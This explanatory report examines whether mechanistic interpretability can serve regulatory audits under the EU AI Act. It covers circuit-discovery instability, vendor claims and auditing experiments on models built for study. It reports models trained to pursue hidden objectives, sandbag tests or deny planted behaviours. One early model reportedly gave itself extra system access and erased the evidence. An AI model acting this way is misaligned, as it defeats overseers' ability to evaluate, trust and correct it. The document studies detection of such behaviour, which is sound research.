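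Sengupta and colleagues outline such a system but do not demonstrate one. They acknowledge that the modular design may reduce a model's raw ability. They also list a lack of standard benchmarks, the heavy demand for computing power and experts, and the risk of "explanation theater", meaning persuasive explanations that fail under scrutiny. They write that the tools, training and institutions needed for real-world governance do not exist at scale.

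Orgad and colleagues would judge a finding less by how deeply it explains a model than by how specific an action it supports and whether anyone has shown that the action works. Under this standard, a circuit diagram in the bank's file would count for little by itself. It would count for more if it led the bank to remove postcodes from applications and a later test showed that the gap in refusals had narrowed. They also want comparisons with simpler methods, since the bank might have found the same problem by swapping postcodes and checking whether the answers changed.

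They doubt that anyone can fully establish a model's goals without interpretability, and they ask whether black-box tests alone could rule out backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. So both groups expect auditors to need evidence from inside the model, and they differ mainly in emphasis. Sengupta and colleagues describe what audits could look like once the methods are reliable, while Orgad and colleagues concentrate on proving that the methods are useful now.

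The second approach, using a finding as a lead, is safer for auditors today because an ordinary test has to confirm the finding before anyone relies on it. Immutable logs of circuit activity would be valuable only if the circuits are real. If the explanation they record is wrong, they could give a regulator false confidence.

### What practitioners expect, and what vendors promise

Between December 2024 and March 2025, Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci interviewed eight legal, compliance and technical experts about explainable AI and the AI Act for *From Regulation to Interaction* (2025). All eight worked in Europe and had at least five years' experience. One was a government official and the rest worked in the private sector, for example as consultants or researchers. The questions were about explainable AI in general rather than mechanistic methods.

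The experts complained that explainability has no agreed definition and that the Act gives little guidance on what counts as interpretable. Several said that companies lack the skills to use the existing tools. One considered even common tools such as SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction, "too technical for most end-users", and circuit diagrams would presumably be harder to understand.

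Two experts said that making a model more interpretable means giving up accuracy. This trade-off could apply to the modular models that Sengupta and colleagues want, but not to probing or patching an existing model, because neither changes the version in use.

Some of the experts feared superficial compliance. One predicted that companies "might adopt easy but ineffective solutions to meet vague legal requirements". The group suggested several remedies, including rules for each sector, explanations designed for the people who use them, and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test a system under a regulator's supervision.

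Eight people cannot represent European industry, especially since Dhaini and colleagues contacted 50 and interviewed those who were interested. However, they reported that the later interviews produced no new themes. The experts were also right that guidance was lacking, and it was still lacking in late 2026 because most of the Act's technical standards were late.

Vendors already offer tools to fill that gap. One is Glassbox, an open-source tool that combines circuit discovery with templates for Annex IV. Its documentation describes the output of a single function call as a "court-ready evidence package", but also includes a disclaimer that the output does not guarantee compliance. In the credit-scoring sample, the user enters one short loan application and two possible answers, "Denied" and "Approved", and the tool scores how faithfully a circuit accounts for the model's choice between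 them. That score applies to one application, whereas the file has to cover every kind of application the system is meant to handle.

Its marketing goes further, with one page showing a Glassbox report that gives the verdict "Grade A · Compliant" and a faithfulness score of 0.89 for a sentence that begins with Mary and John going to the store. The documentation gives a score of 0.49 for what appears to be the same sentence, possibly because the two pages reflect different versions or settings. But the AI Act has no grades for explanations, and the example does not involve a high-risk use.

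Glassbox's website also describes its reports as "Accepted by EU notified bodies". The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not begin until December 2027, so buyers have little public record to check this claim against. For credit scoring, such acceptance would make no legal difference, because the bank assesses its own system.

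## Would two auditors using the same mechanistic method reach the same conclusion?

If two auditors count the bank model's errors on the same 10,000 borrowers, they should get the same number. A mechanistic finding depends on many more choices, so agreement is harder. Researchers have published contradictory explanations even of tiny networks that only do arithmetic.

### Three explanations of one small network

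These networks learned to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. Given two permutations, the network must output the single permutation that has the same effect as doing one after the other. A list of five items has 120 permutations, so there are only 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs, and a researcher can check them all. Mathematicians also understand permutations thoroughly.

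Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that such a network turns each permutation into a matrix (a grid of numbers), multiplies the two matrices and compares the product with every possible answer. Their evidence looked strong. Two patterns predicted by the theory accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores. They also reported finding the matrices in the first and last layers and the products in the middle layer. Deleting the parts that the theory treated as noise did not hurt the network's performance, but deleting the parts the theory relied on made it collapse.

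Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the same setup and reached a different conclusion. They found no matrix multiplication, apart from a simple calculation of whether a permutation is even or odd. In their account, a typical neuron helps rule out one outcome, such as the first item ending up in fifth place. Five items and five places give 25 such checks, which together identify the answer. They argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted this account equally well, and they could not replicate the rest.

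They also tested their account by altering the networks. For example, they replaced the step that sets negative values to zero with one that removes the minus sign. The networks' already tiny error shrank by a factor of about five million, which their account explains but the matrix theory does not predict.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both teams had correctly described individual neurons, but neither had worked out precisely how the neurons combine. Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation that includes both descriptions. They tested it by using it to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy for each of 100 networks without trying every question. The calculation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every question, but it guaranteed nothing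 for roughly half. A calculation based on the explanation by Stander and colleagues guaranteed nothing for any of the networks. This does not refute their explanation, because the conversion from words to a calculation may have been too pessimistic.

Wu and colleagues also repeated the alterations that had made Stander and colleagues confident in their explanation, this time on a network that the explanation could not fit. The results pointed in the same direction as before, so an auditor who relied on those tests could have approved a wrong explanation.

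About twenty months passed between the first paper and the third. Lan and colleagues cite the episode as a reason for the field to develop auditing standards. An audit firm that had six weeks to examine a model with billions of weights would be much less likely to discover a plausible alternative to its explanation.

### One tool with different settings

The three teams analysed their networks in different ways, so a shared tool might have brought their conclusions closer together. In a single-author preprint from August 2026, Mahale tested whether two competent analysts would file compatible statements under the AI Act if they used the same circuit-discovery software on the same model, with different but defensible settings.

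Mahale studied GPT-2 small on the task that Wang and colleagues made standard, completing a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John". Mahale listed seven choices an analyst must make and took every option from a published implementation. One complete set of choices is an analytic specification. Before the main run, Mahale publicly fixed the analysis plan and the thresholds for success, and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome.

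The plan contained 18,480 specifications. One of the software's seven search objectives crashed every time on the software's own standard task, which left 15,840 specifications. The search found a circuit with 7,561 of these.

To compare what the analysts would file, Mahale ran each circuit through the fixed program that converts circuits into Annex IV statements. The middle of the program's three levels of detail is written for people who oversee the system, and it gives only the dominant layers (early, middle or late) and the circuit's size (sparse, moderate or distributed). This allows nine different statements, and all nine occurred. Mahale avoided using a language model for the conversion because inconsistency in the model's output would have been mixed with inconsistency between the circuits.

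The circuits had little in common. Mahale measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits of 100 connections that share 8 have an overlap of 8 ÷ 192, or about 4%. The median overlap across all 28.6 million pairs of specifications was also about 4%, and only 1% of pairs overlapped by more than about 80%.

### The flip rate and the filability rule

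Different circuits might still lead to the same statement, so Mahale also calculated a flip rate, the probability that two randomly chosen specifications produce different statements.

Suppose ten auditors examine the bank's model, each with a different specification. Five conclude that the early layers are mainly responsible for a refusal, three choose the late layers and two choose the middle layers. Ten auditors form 45 pairs. The five who agree form 10 matching pairs, the three form 3, and the two form 1, which makes 14. The other 31 pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 31 ÷ 45, or about 0.69. The general formula is

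F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) ÷ [N(N − 1)]

where N is the number of specifications, n is the number that produce a particular statement, and Σ adds the results for all the statements. Here F = 1 − (20 + 6 + 2) ÷ 90 = 0.69.

Mahale's filability rule uses the share of the most common statement instead. An analyst chooses a tolerance, α, and may file the statement only if its share is at least 1 − α. In the example, the largest share is 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5. With a tolerance of 20%, the share must be at least 0.8, so the analyst may not file the statement.

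On GPT-2 small, the flip rate was 73.2%, above the 20% that Mahale had set in advance as the level beyond which the evidence would count as unstable. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", had a share of 41.1%, while even the loosest tolerance required 80%. The next most common, "late layers, sparse", had 28.5% and contradicts the first about the same model doing the same task.

Simpler statements still differed. The shortest version for people affected by a decision, which is based on the most influential part of the input, took only two forms. The more common form accounted for 72.9% of the statements, and 39.5% of pairs disagreed. In the bank's case, one auditor might tell a rejected applicant that her missed payments mattered most, while another might name her short employment.

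The filability rule spares regulators from deciding which settings are correct. But it permits more disagreement than the tolerance suggests. If eight of ten auditors make one statement and two make another, the first statement passes at a 20% tolerance, although 16 of the 45 pairs of auditors, or 36%, disagree.

Passing the rule would not show that a statement is true either. When Mahale built circuits by choosing connections at random, those with 1,000 or more connections touched every component of the model and all produced the same statement, so they would pass with a perfect score. A regulator who adopted the rule should therefore also require a comparison with random circuits. The company also declares which specifications are defensible, so it could exclude those that give an inconvenient answer unless someone reviews the list.

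### Which choices matter most

A regulator could try to improve agreement by fixing one setting for everyone. The table shows how often statements would still differ.

| Choice made the same for everyone | Options in the plan | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Metric for judging a circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| What replaces the activations outside the circuit | 7 | 70.1% |
| Objective used to rank connections | 7 (6 worked) | 70.2% |
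| Threshold for keeping connections | 3 | 70.7% |
| How the altered prompts differ from the originals | 4 | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

The metric matters most, but standardising it would still leave most pairs in disagreement. A regulator could also easily standardise the wrong setting. Circuit size depended mainly on how analysts altered prompts and replaced activations, and hardly at all on the metric, so a regulator who looked only at circuit size would standardise those two steps and leave the flip rate at about 70%.

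Much of the disagreement arose because one analyst found a small circuit and another a large one, within a range of 10 to 10,000 connections. Among circuits with the same number of connections, the flip rate falls to 27.5%. It is 27.1% if the statement also mentions only the layers. A regulator could get much of this improvement by telling every analyst to report a circuit of the same size, although the choice of size would be somewhat arbitrary.

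The 27.5% is an average of very different results. Circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 connections never disagreed, while smaller circuits had flip rates between 34% and 58%. The agreement among the largest circuits is not very reassuring, because random circuits of that size agree just as well. A statement about a circuit that includes nearly every component is probably not very informative.

Circuit discovery does find something real. With size held constant, discovered circuits were clearly more stable than random ones, which had a flip rate of 42.3%. Without that adjustment, discovered circuits had the higher flip rate, at 73.2% compared with 67.7% for random ones. Mahale reported both results and warned that the unadjusted comparison is misleading because it reflects the mix of circuit sizes.

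### How far Mahale's result can be trusted

The flip rate excludes 52.3% of the specifications that ran because no circuit met their threshold. The share excluded varied by metric. Comprehensiveness measures how much performance falls when the analyst removes the circuit, and almost every specification that used it found a circuit. But 78% of the specifications that used sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone, found none. Comprehensiveness therefore supplied 52% of the final results instead of the planned 25%, and a more balanced set might have a different flip rate.

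The missing results are also a problem for auditors, because if two analysts choose specifications at random from the 15,840, there is about a 50% chance that one finds a circuit and the other finds nothing. The flip rate does not count this kind of disagreement.

Real analysts, however, do not choose settings at random. They attend the same courses, copy settings from well-known papers and often accept the software's defaults, so they would probably agree more often than Mahale's specifications did. Two auditors who both used the defaults might agree perfectly, but that would show only that they used the same settings, and a bank's own expert could challenge their conclusion by changing one of them.

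The study covers one task on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Mahale has pre-registered a replication on Pythia-160m, which has a different architecture, but had not run it when the August version appeared. Because the two models are about the same size, the replication could show whether the result holds for another kind of model but not whether it holds for a much larger one.

### Different circuits, perhaps one mechanism

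A defender of circuit discovery could accept all these figures but deny that the analysts really disagree. Mahale reports that Bayat Makou, Niu, Dutta and Gurevych varied the inputs while keeping the task the same, and found that circuits made of different parts carried out the same computation. If so, Mahale's specifications may have produced different but equivalent circuits.

Mahale replied with a test based on the idea that equivalent circuits should get the same prompts right and the same prompts wrong. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of prompts. But two circuits that are each right 70% of the time would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of prompts even if their successes were unrelated. Mahale's circuits scored 0.015 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this by giving 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

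This is good evidence that the circuits are not interchangeable, but it doesn't settle what happens inside the model. A circuit's success depends partly on what the analyst puts in place of everything outside it, so two circuits could fail on different prompts because the analysts tested them differently. The largest circuits were also right on about 95% of prompts and agreed on 92%. They differed mainly in which rare mistakes they made, which would not matter for some purposes.

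Even if the objection is correct, a supervisor who receives one audit report naming the early layers and another naming the late layers still cannot tell that both describe the same mechanism.

### When analysts answer different questions

Part of the disagreement comes from how analysts measure faithfulness. For the sentence about Mary and John, they usually start by measuring how much higher the whole model scores "Mary" than "John". They then disable everything outside the circuit and calculate how much of that gap remains. If the gap is 4 points in the whole model and 3 in the circuit, the circuit is 75% faithful.

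To disable a component, the analyst has to replace its activations with something. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven published studies and found that no two did this in the same way. The paper also tested the best-known circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had reported a faithfulness of 87%. With other reasonable methods, the same circuit scored above 100% or below 0%. A score above 100% means that the circuit gives the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the whole model does, and a score below 0% means that it ranks the wrong name higher.

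Even the order of the arithmetic changed the result. Suppose the model's preference is 4 points on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. An analyst who averages first compares 2.5 with 2.5 and reports that the circuit's preference is 100% of the model's. An analyst who calculates a percentage for each prompt gets 75% and 200%, and reports an average of 137.5%. Similarly, one set of METR's runs with GPT-5.6 Sol gave very different time horizons depending on how METR scored cheating.

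The results also varied widely between prompts. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit performs the task faithfully on average but not for many individual prompts. An auditor could use an average to describe the bank's model in general, but would need to check the circuit again before using it to explain why one applicant was refused.

Two auditors can reach different conclusions without either making a mistake. Suppose every loan application uses the same form, and one component of the model tracks the form's layout. If one auditor replaces that component's activations with those from another application, the component looks irrelevant because the layout is the same in both. If the other auditor replaces the activations with zeros, the layout information is lost and the component looks essential. The results differ because the first auditor tested whether the component helps distinguish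 applicants, while the second tested whether the model can process the form without it.

Miller and colleagues demonstrated this with two tiny models that researchers had built from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. Three automatic search methods had seemed to miss parts of these circuits, but all three found them perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuits with the same kind of replacement that the methods used. Auditors could prevent this sort of disagreement by stating exactly which question they are using the circuit to answer, which is much easier than fixing a defect in the methods.

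### The same settings with different prompts

Auditors who agree on every setting may still choose different examples. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the effect of this choice with bootstrap resampling. In the bank example, an analyst with 500 applications would draw 500 from them at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and then search for a circuit again. Méloux and colleagues did this 100 times for each of three language models and three tasks.

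Two circuits from resampled data overlapped by 56% on average across the models and tasks. Circuits from newly generated or reworded prompts overlapped by about 80%. Both figures are much higher than the 14% average in Mahale's study, where the settings also varied. The studies used different models and methods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the analyst's settings cause more disagreement than the choice of prompts.

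Some of the remaining variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each connection on each prompt. The effects typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half their average size. With the faster approximation that most analysts use, the variation was often larger than the average. A connection that matters on one set of prompts can therefore easily drop out of the circuit on another.

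Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling exceeds 80%. An auditor could run this check on any circuit a company files, and a low result would be a good reason to ask for more data or better approximations. However, a high result would show stability only under the settings the company chose.

### When more data would not help

If several explanations fit the model's behaviour perfectly, more data cannot distinguish between them. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looks for it in networks small enough to examine completely.

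One of the networks tested had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned to answer "yes" if exactly one of two inputs is on. An exhaustive search of its possible circuits found 85 that followed this rule perfectly without the rest of the network. Each circuit could be read as a series of logical steps, such as "and" and "or", in about 536 valid ways on average, so this tiny network had more than 45,000 explanations. Most of them were incompatible with one another, and the usual criteria gave no way to choose between them.

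In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, preferring the circuit with the fewest parts did not single out one explanation either. They also doubted that an auditor should reject a completely different explanation just because it has one extra neuron.

The bank could face the same difficulty. Suppose two circuits both reproduce all of its model's decisions, but only one uses the postcode. An auditor who found only the other might report that postcodes play no part in refusals. Testing both circuits on more ordinary applications would not distinguish them if they always gave the same answer. The auditor would have to intervene, for example by changing only the postcode and checking whether the whole model's decision changes.

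Mahale's results are consistent with non-identifiability, but they do not prove it, because unstable circuits can also result from too few prompts or poor approximations. If such noise is the main cause, better tools should gradually bring auditors into agreement. If the model has many equally valid explanations, auditors will agree only if a standard specifies which kind to prefer.

### Larger models and newer methods

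The limited evidence on larger models suggests that their circuits are less stable. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard found that circuits in Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, were less stable than those in GPT-2 small. Circuits in a version trained to follow instructions were about as unstable. Changing the method's settings also had a large effect. On a task that involved choosing a later year, six of seven configurations produced circuits that differed from the model on about 20% of prompts, so an auditor could not have used accuracy to choose among those six. Yet one of them overlapped with the most typical circuit by only 9%.

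The two models also differ in design and training data, so this comparison does not prove that size causes the problem. On the Mary and John task, the circuits in the instruction-following version had only 3 to 12 connections and gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts. Circuits that explain so little may vary for that reason alone, and a better search might find more stable ones.

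Experiments on tiny networks suggest that widening a network increases the number of circuit explanations, while training it on more tasks reduces it. When Méloux, Portet and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. When they trained a network on several tasks at once, the number fell, though there was no clear further drop after four tasks. Large language models are much bigger than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so extrapolating to them from either trend alone would be unreliable.

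Newer methods may avoid only some of these problems. An attribution graph describes a single input, so the analyst does not have to average over hundreds of prompts. But the analyst still decides which weak links to delete, and the graph depends on features that can change when someone retrains the sparse autoencoder. The variance study covers one family of circuit-discovery methods. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard argue that any method that averages noisy scores and then applies a cut-off faces the same difficulty, but they leave measuring its effect on each method to future work.

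### Whether the explanation has to be unique

Méloux, Portet and colleagues also question whether an explanation must be unique. For practical purposes, an explanation may only need to predict the model's behavior or let someone change it. By that standard, two contradictory circuits can both be useful.

Whether another auditor would find the same circuit matters a great deal if the bank files the circuit as its account of how the model decides, because a supervisor who repeats the analysis with other reasonable settings may get an account that contradicts it. It does not matter if the bank only uses the circuit as a reason to remove postcodes and measure the gap in refusals again, because the measured gap is then the evidence.

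## Have mechanistic methods found problems that other audit methods missed?

A mechanistic method could be useful for detecting problems even if its explanations are unstable. Two auditors can disagree about which circuit makes the bank's model refuse loans and still both notice that something is wrong with the model. Researchers can measure how often a method finds problems without knowing whether its explanations are right. They plant a flaw in a model and ask auditors who don't know what the flaw is to find it. They then compare auditors who can examine the model's internals with auditors who can only talk to it.

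### From human teams to automated auditors

Many later experiments build on *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to get high scores from the reward model, the system that scores answers during training, by exploiting its flaws. Four teams of people searched for the goal, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

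*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the goal by inspecting the active features of a sparse autoencoder. But they also had other tools, some of which needed no access to the model's internals. For example, an auditor can make a model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may reveal things it has learned to leave out of its replies. The experiment therefore showed that people with a mixed set of tools can find a hidden goal, but not that they needed the autoencoder.

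People also can't repeat such a search once they know the answer. Researchers can run an AI agent hundreds of times with different tools, because it can start each search without knowing the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested an auditor on 56 language models. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or making up citations, and had been trained not to admit it. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

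The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. With each, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the agent. The best tool made the model under audit continue raw text outside the usual chat format.

White-box tools gave mixed results. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with more effective training against confessing, agents with white-box tools did nearly four percentage points worse than agents that only chatted. One tool, which steered models towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

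In one case a sparse autoencoder clearly helped. The planted behaviour was a bias against laws regulating AI, and agents that only chatted almost never found it:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful attempts out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 8 |
| Activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations | 14 |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with a helper model (black-box) | 15 |
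| Continuing raw text, with a helper model (black-box) | 15 |

The autoencoder showed active features for AI governance and regulation. The agent then questioned the model about AI policy until the bias appeared in its answers. But two black-box tools also found the bias almost every time. The experiment would have looked like a success for mechanistic methods if it had compared the autoencoder only with ordinary chat.

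A different method exposed a problem that none of the white-box tools helped the agent find. Some models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When the model was made to write the user's messages, the invented users kept saying they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the problem in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

The agent caused some of these failures. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. A human expert might have investigated those features. But an audit firm would probably also have to rely on software for much of this work, because an autoencoder produces far more output than people can read.

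### The best result for internal access

Internal access made a much larger difference in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which compared 33 specially trained models with their versions from before that training. The researchers ran both versions on ordinary web text, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and averaged the differences over the first few words. They then translated the result into words and used it to steer the model.

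The traces were easy to read. A model trained on false facts about baking produced words such as "culinary", even though the web text was not about food. An agent given these traces was more than twice as good as a chat-only agent at identifying the general subject of the training, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

An auditor could use this method if a company bought a general-purpose model and trained it further on its own data. If the bank built the language model that reads loan applications this way, the auditor could compare the model before and after the extra training and might find that the training was largely about particular neighbourhoods. But the auditor would need the weights or activations of both versions, and knowing what the training was about would not show whether the model treats applicants unfairly.

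The researchers suspect that the traces come from overfitting to a very uniform set of examples. They warn that models trained on broader data may not have such readable traces.

### Honest models that looked suspicious

The planted-flaw experiments described so far measured how often auditors found a flaw, but an auditor who called every model flawed would also find every flaw. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, therefore included honest models in its experiment.

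*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in detecting sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging. Some of the other three had harmless oddities that might look suspicious. A second team had 160 person-hours to decide which models were sandbagging. It could read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes to look for signs of deception in the activations. It then had another 80 person-hours, when it could also train the models.

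| Model | What it was | Verdict without training the models | Verdict with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | Not flagged | Flagged |
| Oak | Sandbagging | Flagged | Not flagged |
| Baobab | Honest | Flagged | Flagged |
| Maple | Honest | Flagged | Not flagged |
| Yew | Honest | Flagged | Flagged |

The auditors got one of the five models right at first and two at the end. After the first phase, they wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was one of the two models that were sandbagging.

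The probes did better than the black-box methods. They correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model, and the auditors would have made somewhat better predictions if they had relied on the probes more. But the probes also raised false alarms, and the auditors found the results hard to interpret and validate, so they gave the probes little weight. That was reasonable, because the auditors had no good way to tell correct alarms from false ones.

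Training was the most effective way to detect sandbagging. The researchers could restore the full performance of both sandbagging models by training them on a single correct example of the test, but the auditors ran out of time to try this on the task where Oak was hiding its ability. Training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. Training also requires access to the weights, or at least permission to train the model, but it doesn't require anyone to explain the model's internal computations.

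Taylor and colleagues say that ten models (including five from a practice round) and one team of auditors are too few to estimate detection rates. The experiment shows that these methods can fail against people trying to defeat them, but not how often they would fail on a model that nobody had designed to mislead an auditor.

### When a model explains itself badly

Auditors have most reason to look inside a model when they can't trust its own account of what it does. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Pando* by training 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts about each case. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of those facts.

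Some models learned to explain the real rule, some learned to give a false explanation, and the rest had no training in explaining themselves. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the others. Some agents also received the model's explanation or the output of one white-box tool. The table shows the share of decisions they predicted correctly:

| What the agent saw | No training in explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
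|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Ten decisions and the model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Ten decisions and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Ten decisions and a sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Ten decisions and circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

The agent did best by simply reading the model's explanation when that explanation was truthful. Otherwise, relevance patching helped by about four or five percentage points. This method traces the answer backwards through the network to estimate how much each input contributed to it. It helped more with identifying which facts the rule used, raising the agent's score from 61.6% to 78.4% for models with no training in explanation, on a measure that counts both missed facts and wrongly named ones.

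Plain gradient attribution, a simpler method that measures how sensitive the answer is to each input, helped by about three points. The remaining white-box tools gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that these tools' output mostly reflected which fact was present and hardly reflected whether the decision depended on it. In the bank's case, such a tool might show that the model had read the applicant's postcode, which the auditor could already see on the form.

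The relevance patching result is good evidence that internal access can help when a model's explanation is false or missing. But the gain was modest, and the agents could not choose which cases to test, something a real auditor can often do.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

The flaws in these experiments were planted, unlike the faults that matter most in real audits. If planted flaws are easier to find, the methods would succeed less often in real audits than they did in these experiments.

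Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method used to plant a quirk in a model affects whether auditors can identify it. They gave 61 small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used different training methods for models with the same quirk, but adjusted the training so that these models showed it about equally often. They then tried to identify the quirks with activation oracles, steering and two tools that translate activations into words.

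How well the tools worked depended strongly on the training method, as well as on the quirk and the type of model. Quirks were often harder to find when the training method more closely followed the developer's original process. A tool's score may therefore partly reflect how the flaw was planted. These models had only about a billion parameters, so the size of the effect could differ in larger models.

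In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected strange behaviour that language models had developed on their own, rather than planting flaws, and looked for its causes by editing prompts. For example, Google's Gemma model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. It made the mistake in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which showed that the original names had caused the mistake.

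The researchers then asked another AI agent to predict whether particular edits would change a model's behaviour. The agent could read the conversation and, in some runs, also use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary sentences. None of the three improved its predictions. The tools still didn't help when the researchers repeated the experiment with agents from three companies and had another model optimise the instructions overnight.

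This differs from many of the results with planted flaws, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest why. A planted flaw often leaves something out of place, such as activations about cats while the model is discussing physics, but the causes of natural behaviour are usually already in the prompt. A tool might show that Gemma was representing both the input names and the range, but not that the names caused the mistake. When an edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output included the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

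The experiment covered only tools that read activations, so methods that trace circuits or change activations might do better. It excluded patching and steering because changing the model would come close to running the test whose result the agent had to predict. An auditor could also test all the causes by editing prompts, without needing an internal method. The tools would be more valuable for questions that prompt edits can't settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it had silently recognised a test.

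### What Anthropic has reported about its own models

Developers face such questions before they release a model. Many publish a system card describing a new model's tests and risks. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 include findings from interpretability tools, according to Karvonen and colleagues. Anthropic used the tools to investigate questions such as whether a model, without saying so, had recognised a test or was thinking about how someone would grade its answer. Nobody knew the right answers, and Anthropic presented most of the examples with warnings about how far to trust them.

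Bazzani and Mossing (2026) give two examples in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. While training Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's researchers found cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned one. In another investigation, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself more access to a computer system and then removed the evidence. The autoencoder described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

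Investigators could presumably learn from logs that Mythos Preview had broken the rules and deleted the evidence, and the tool added a possible motive. With Opus 4.8, the finding itself came from the tool, and the model's written output could not confirm it.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two networks. One describes a set of activations in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, whether or not they are true. Bazzani and Mossing write that the descriptions often contain significant fabrications. They reduced the number of false claims by adding a short stage of training in which another model checked the facts. But extending the usual training made some auditing results worse, even as the reconstructions kept improving.

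*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured the difference between a description that fits an activation and one that is true. The correct description of an activation scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But it scored higher than fluent versions containing one to four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A description can therefore clearly belong to the right moment in a conversation and still be wrong about what the model was doing.

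In some cases, a stronger model could replace the interpretability tool just by reading the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to judge a writer's native language, the period of a book and the age of a blogger. It usually did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B had done with only the text. An auditor who compares an internal method with a weak model's reading of the text may credit the method for information that a stronger model would have found there.

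An outsider would struggle to check any of Anthropic's findings because, as Orgad and colleagues point out, the most powerful models are often proprietary. To check the finding that Opus 4.8 seemed to be thinking about a grader, a regulator would need access to the model, the autoencoder and the original conversations. Even then, repeating the analysis would confirm that the tool had produced the description, but not whether the description was true.

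### How false alarms change the meaning of a warning

Suppose a regulator screens 10,000 models for a hidden flaw that 1% of them have. Its detector catches 90% of flawed models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. It therefore flags 90 of the 100 flawed models and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged models, or about 15%, have the flaw.

A model that the detector flags is about 15 times as likely to be flawed as one chosen at random. But a regulator who banned every flagged model would ban more than five clean models for each flawed one.

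The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate and on how common the flaw is:

| Share of models with the flaw | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 90 | about 50 | 65% |
| 20% | 5% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |

In the last row, the regulator might have screened only models that had already behaved suspiciously. An alarm is then much more likely to be correct, even though the detector is the same. An internal finding about a model with a record of misconduct therefore deserves more weight than the same finding from routine screening.

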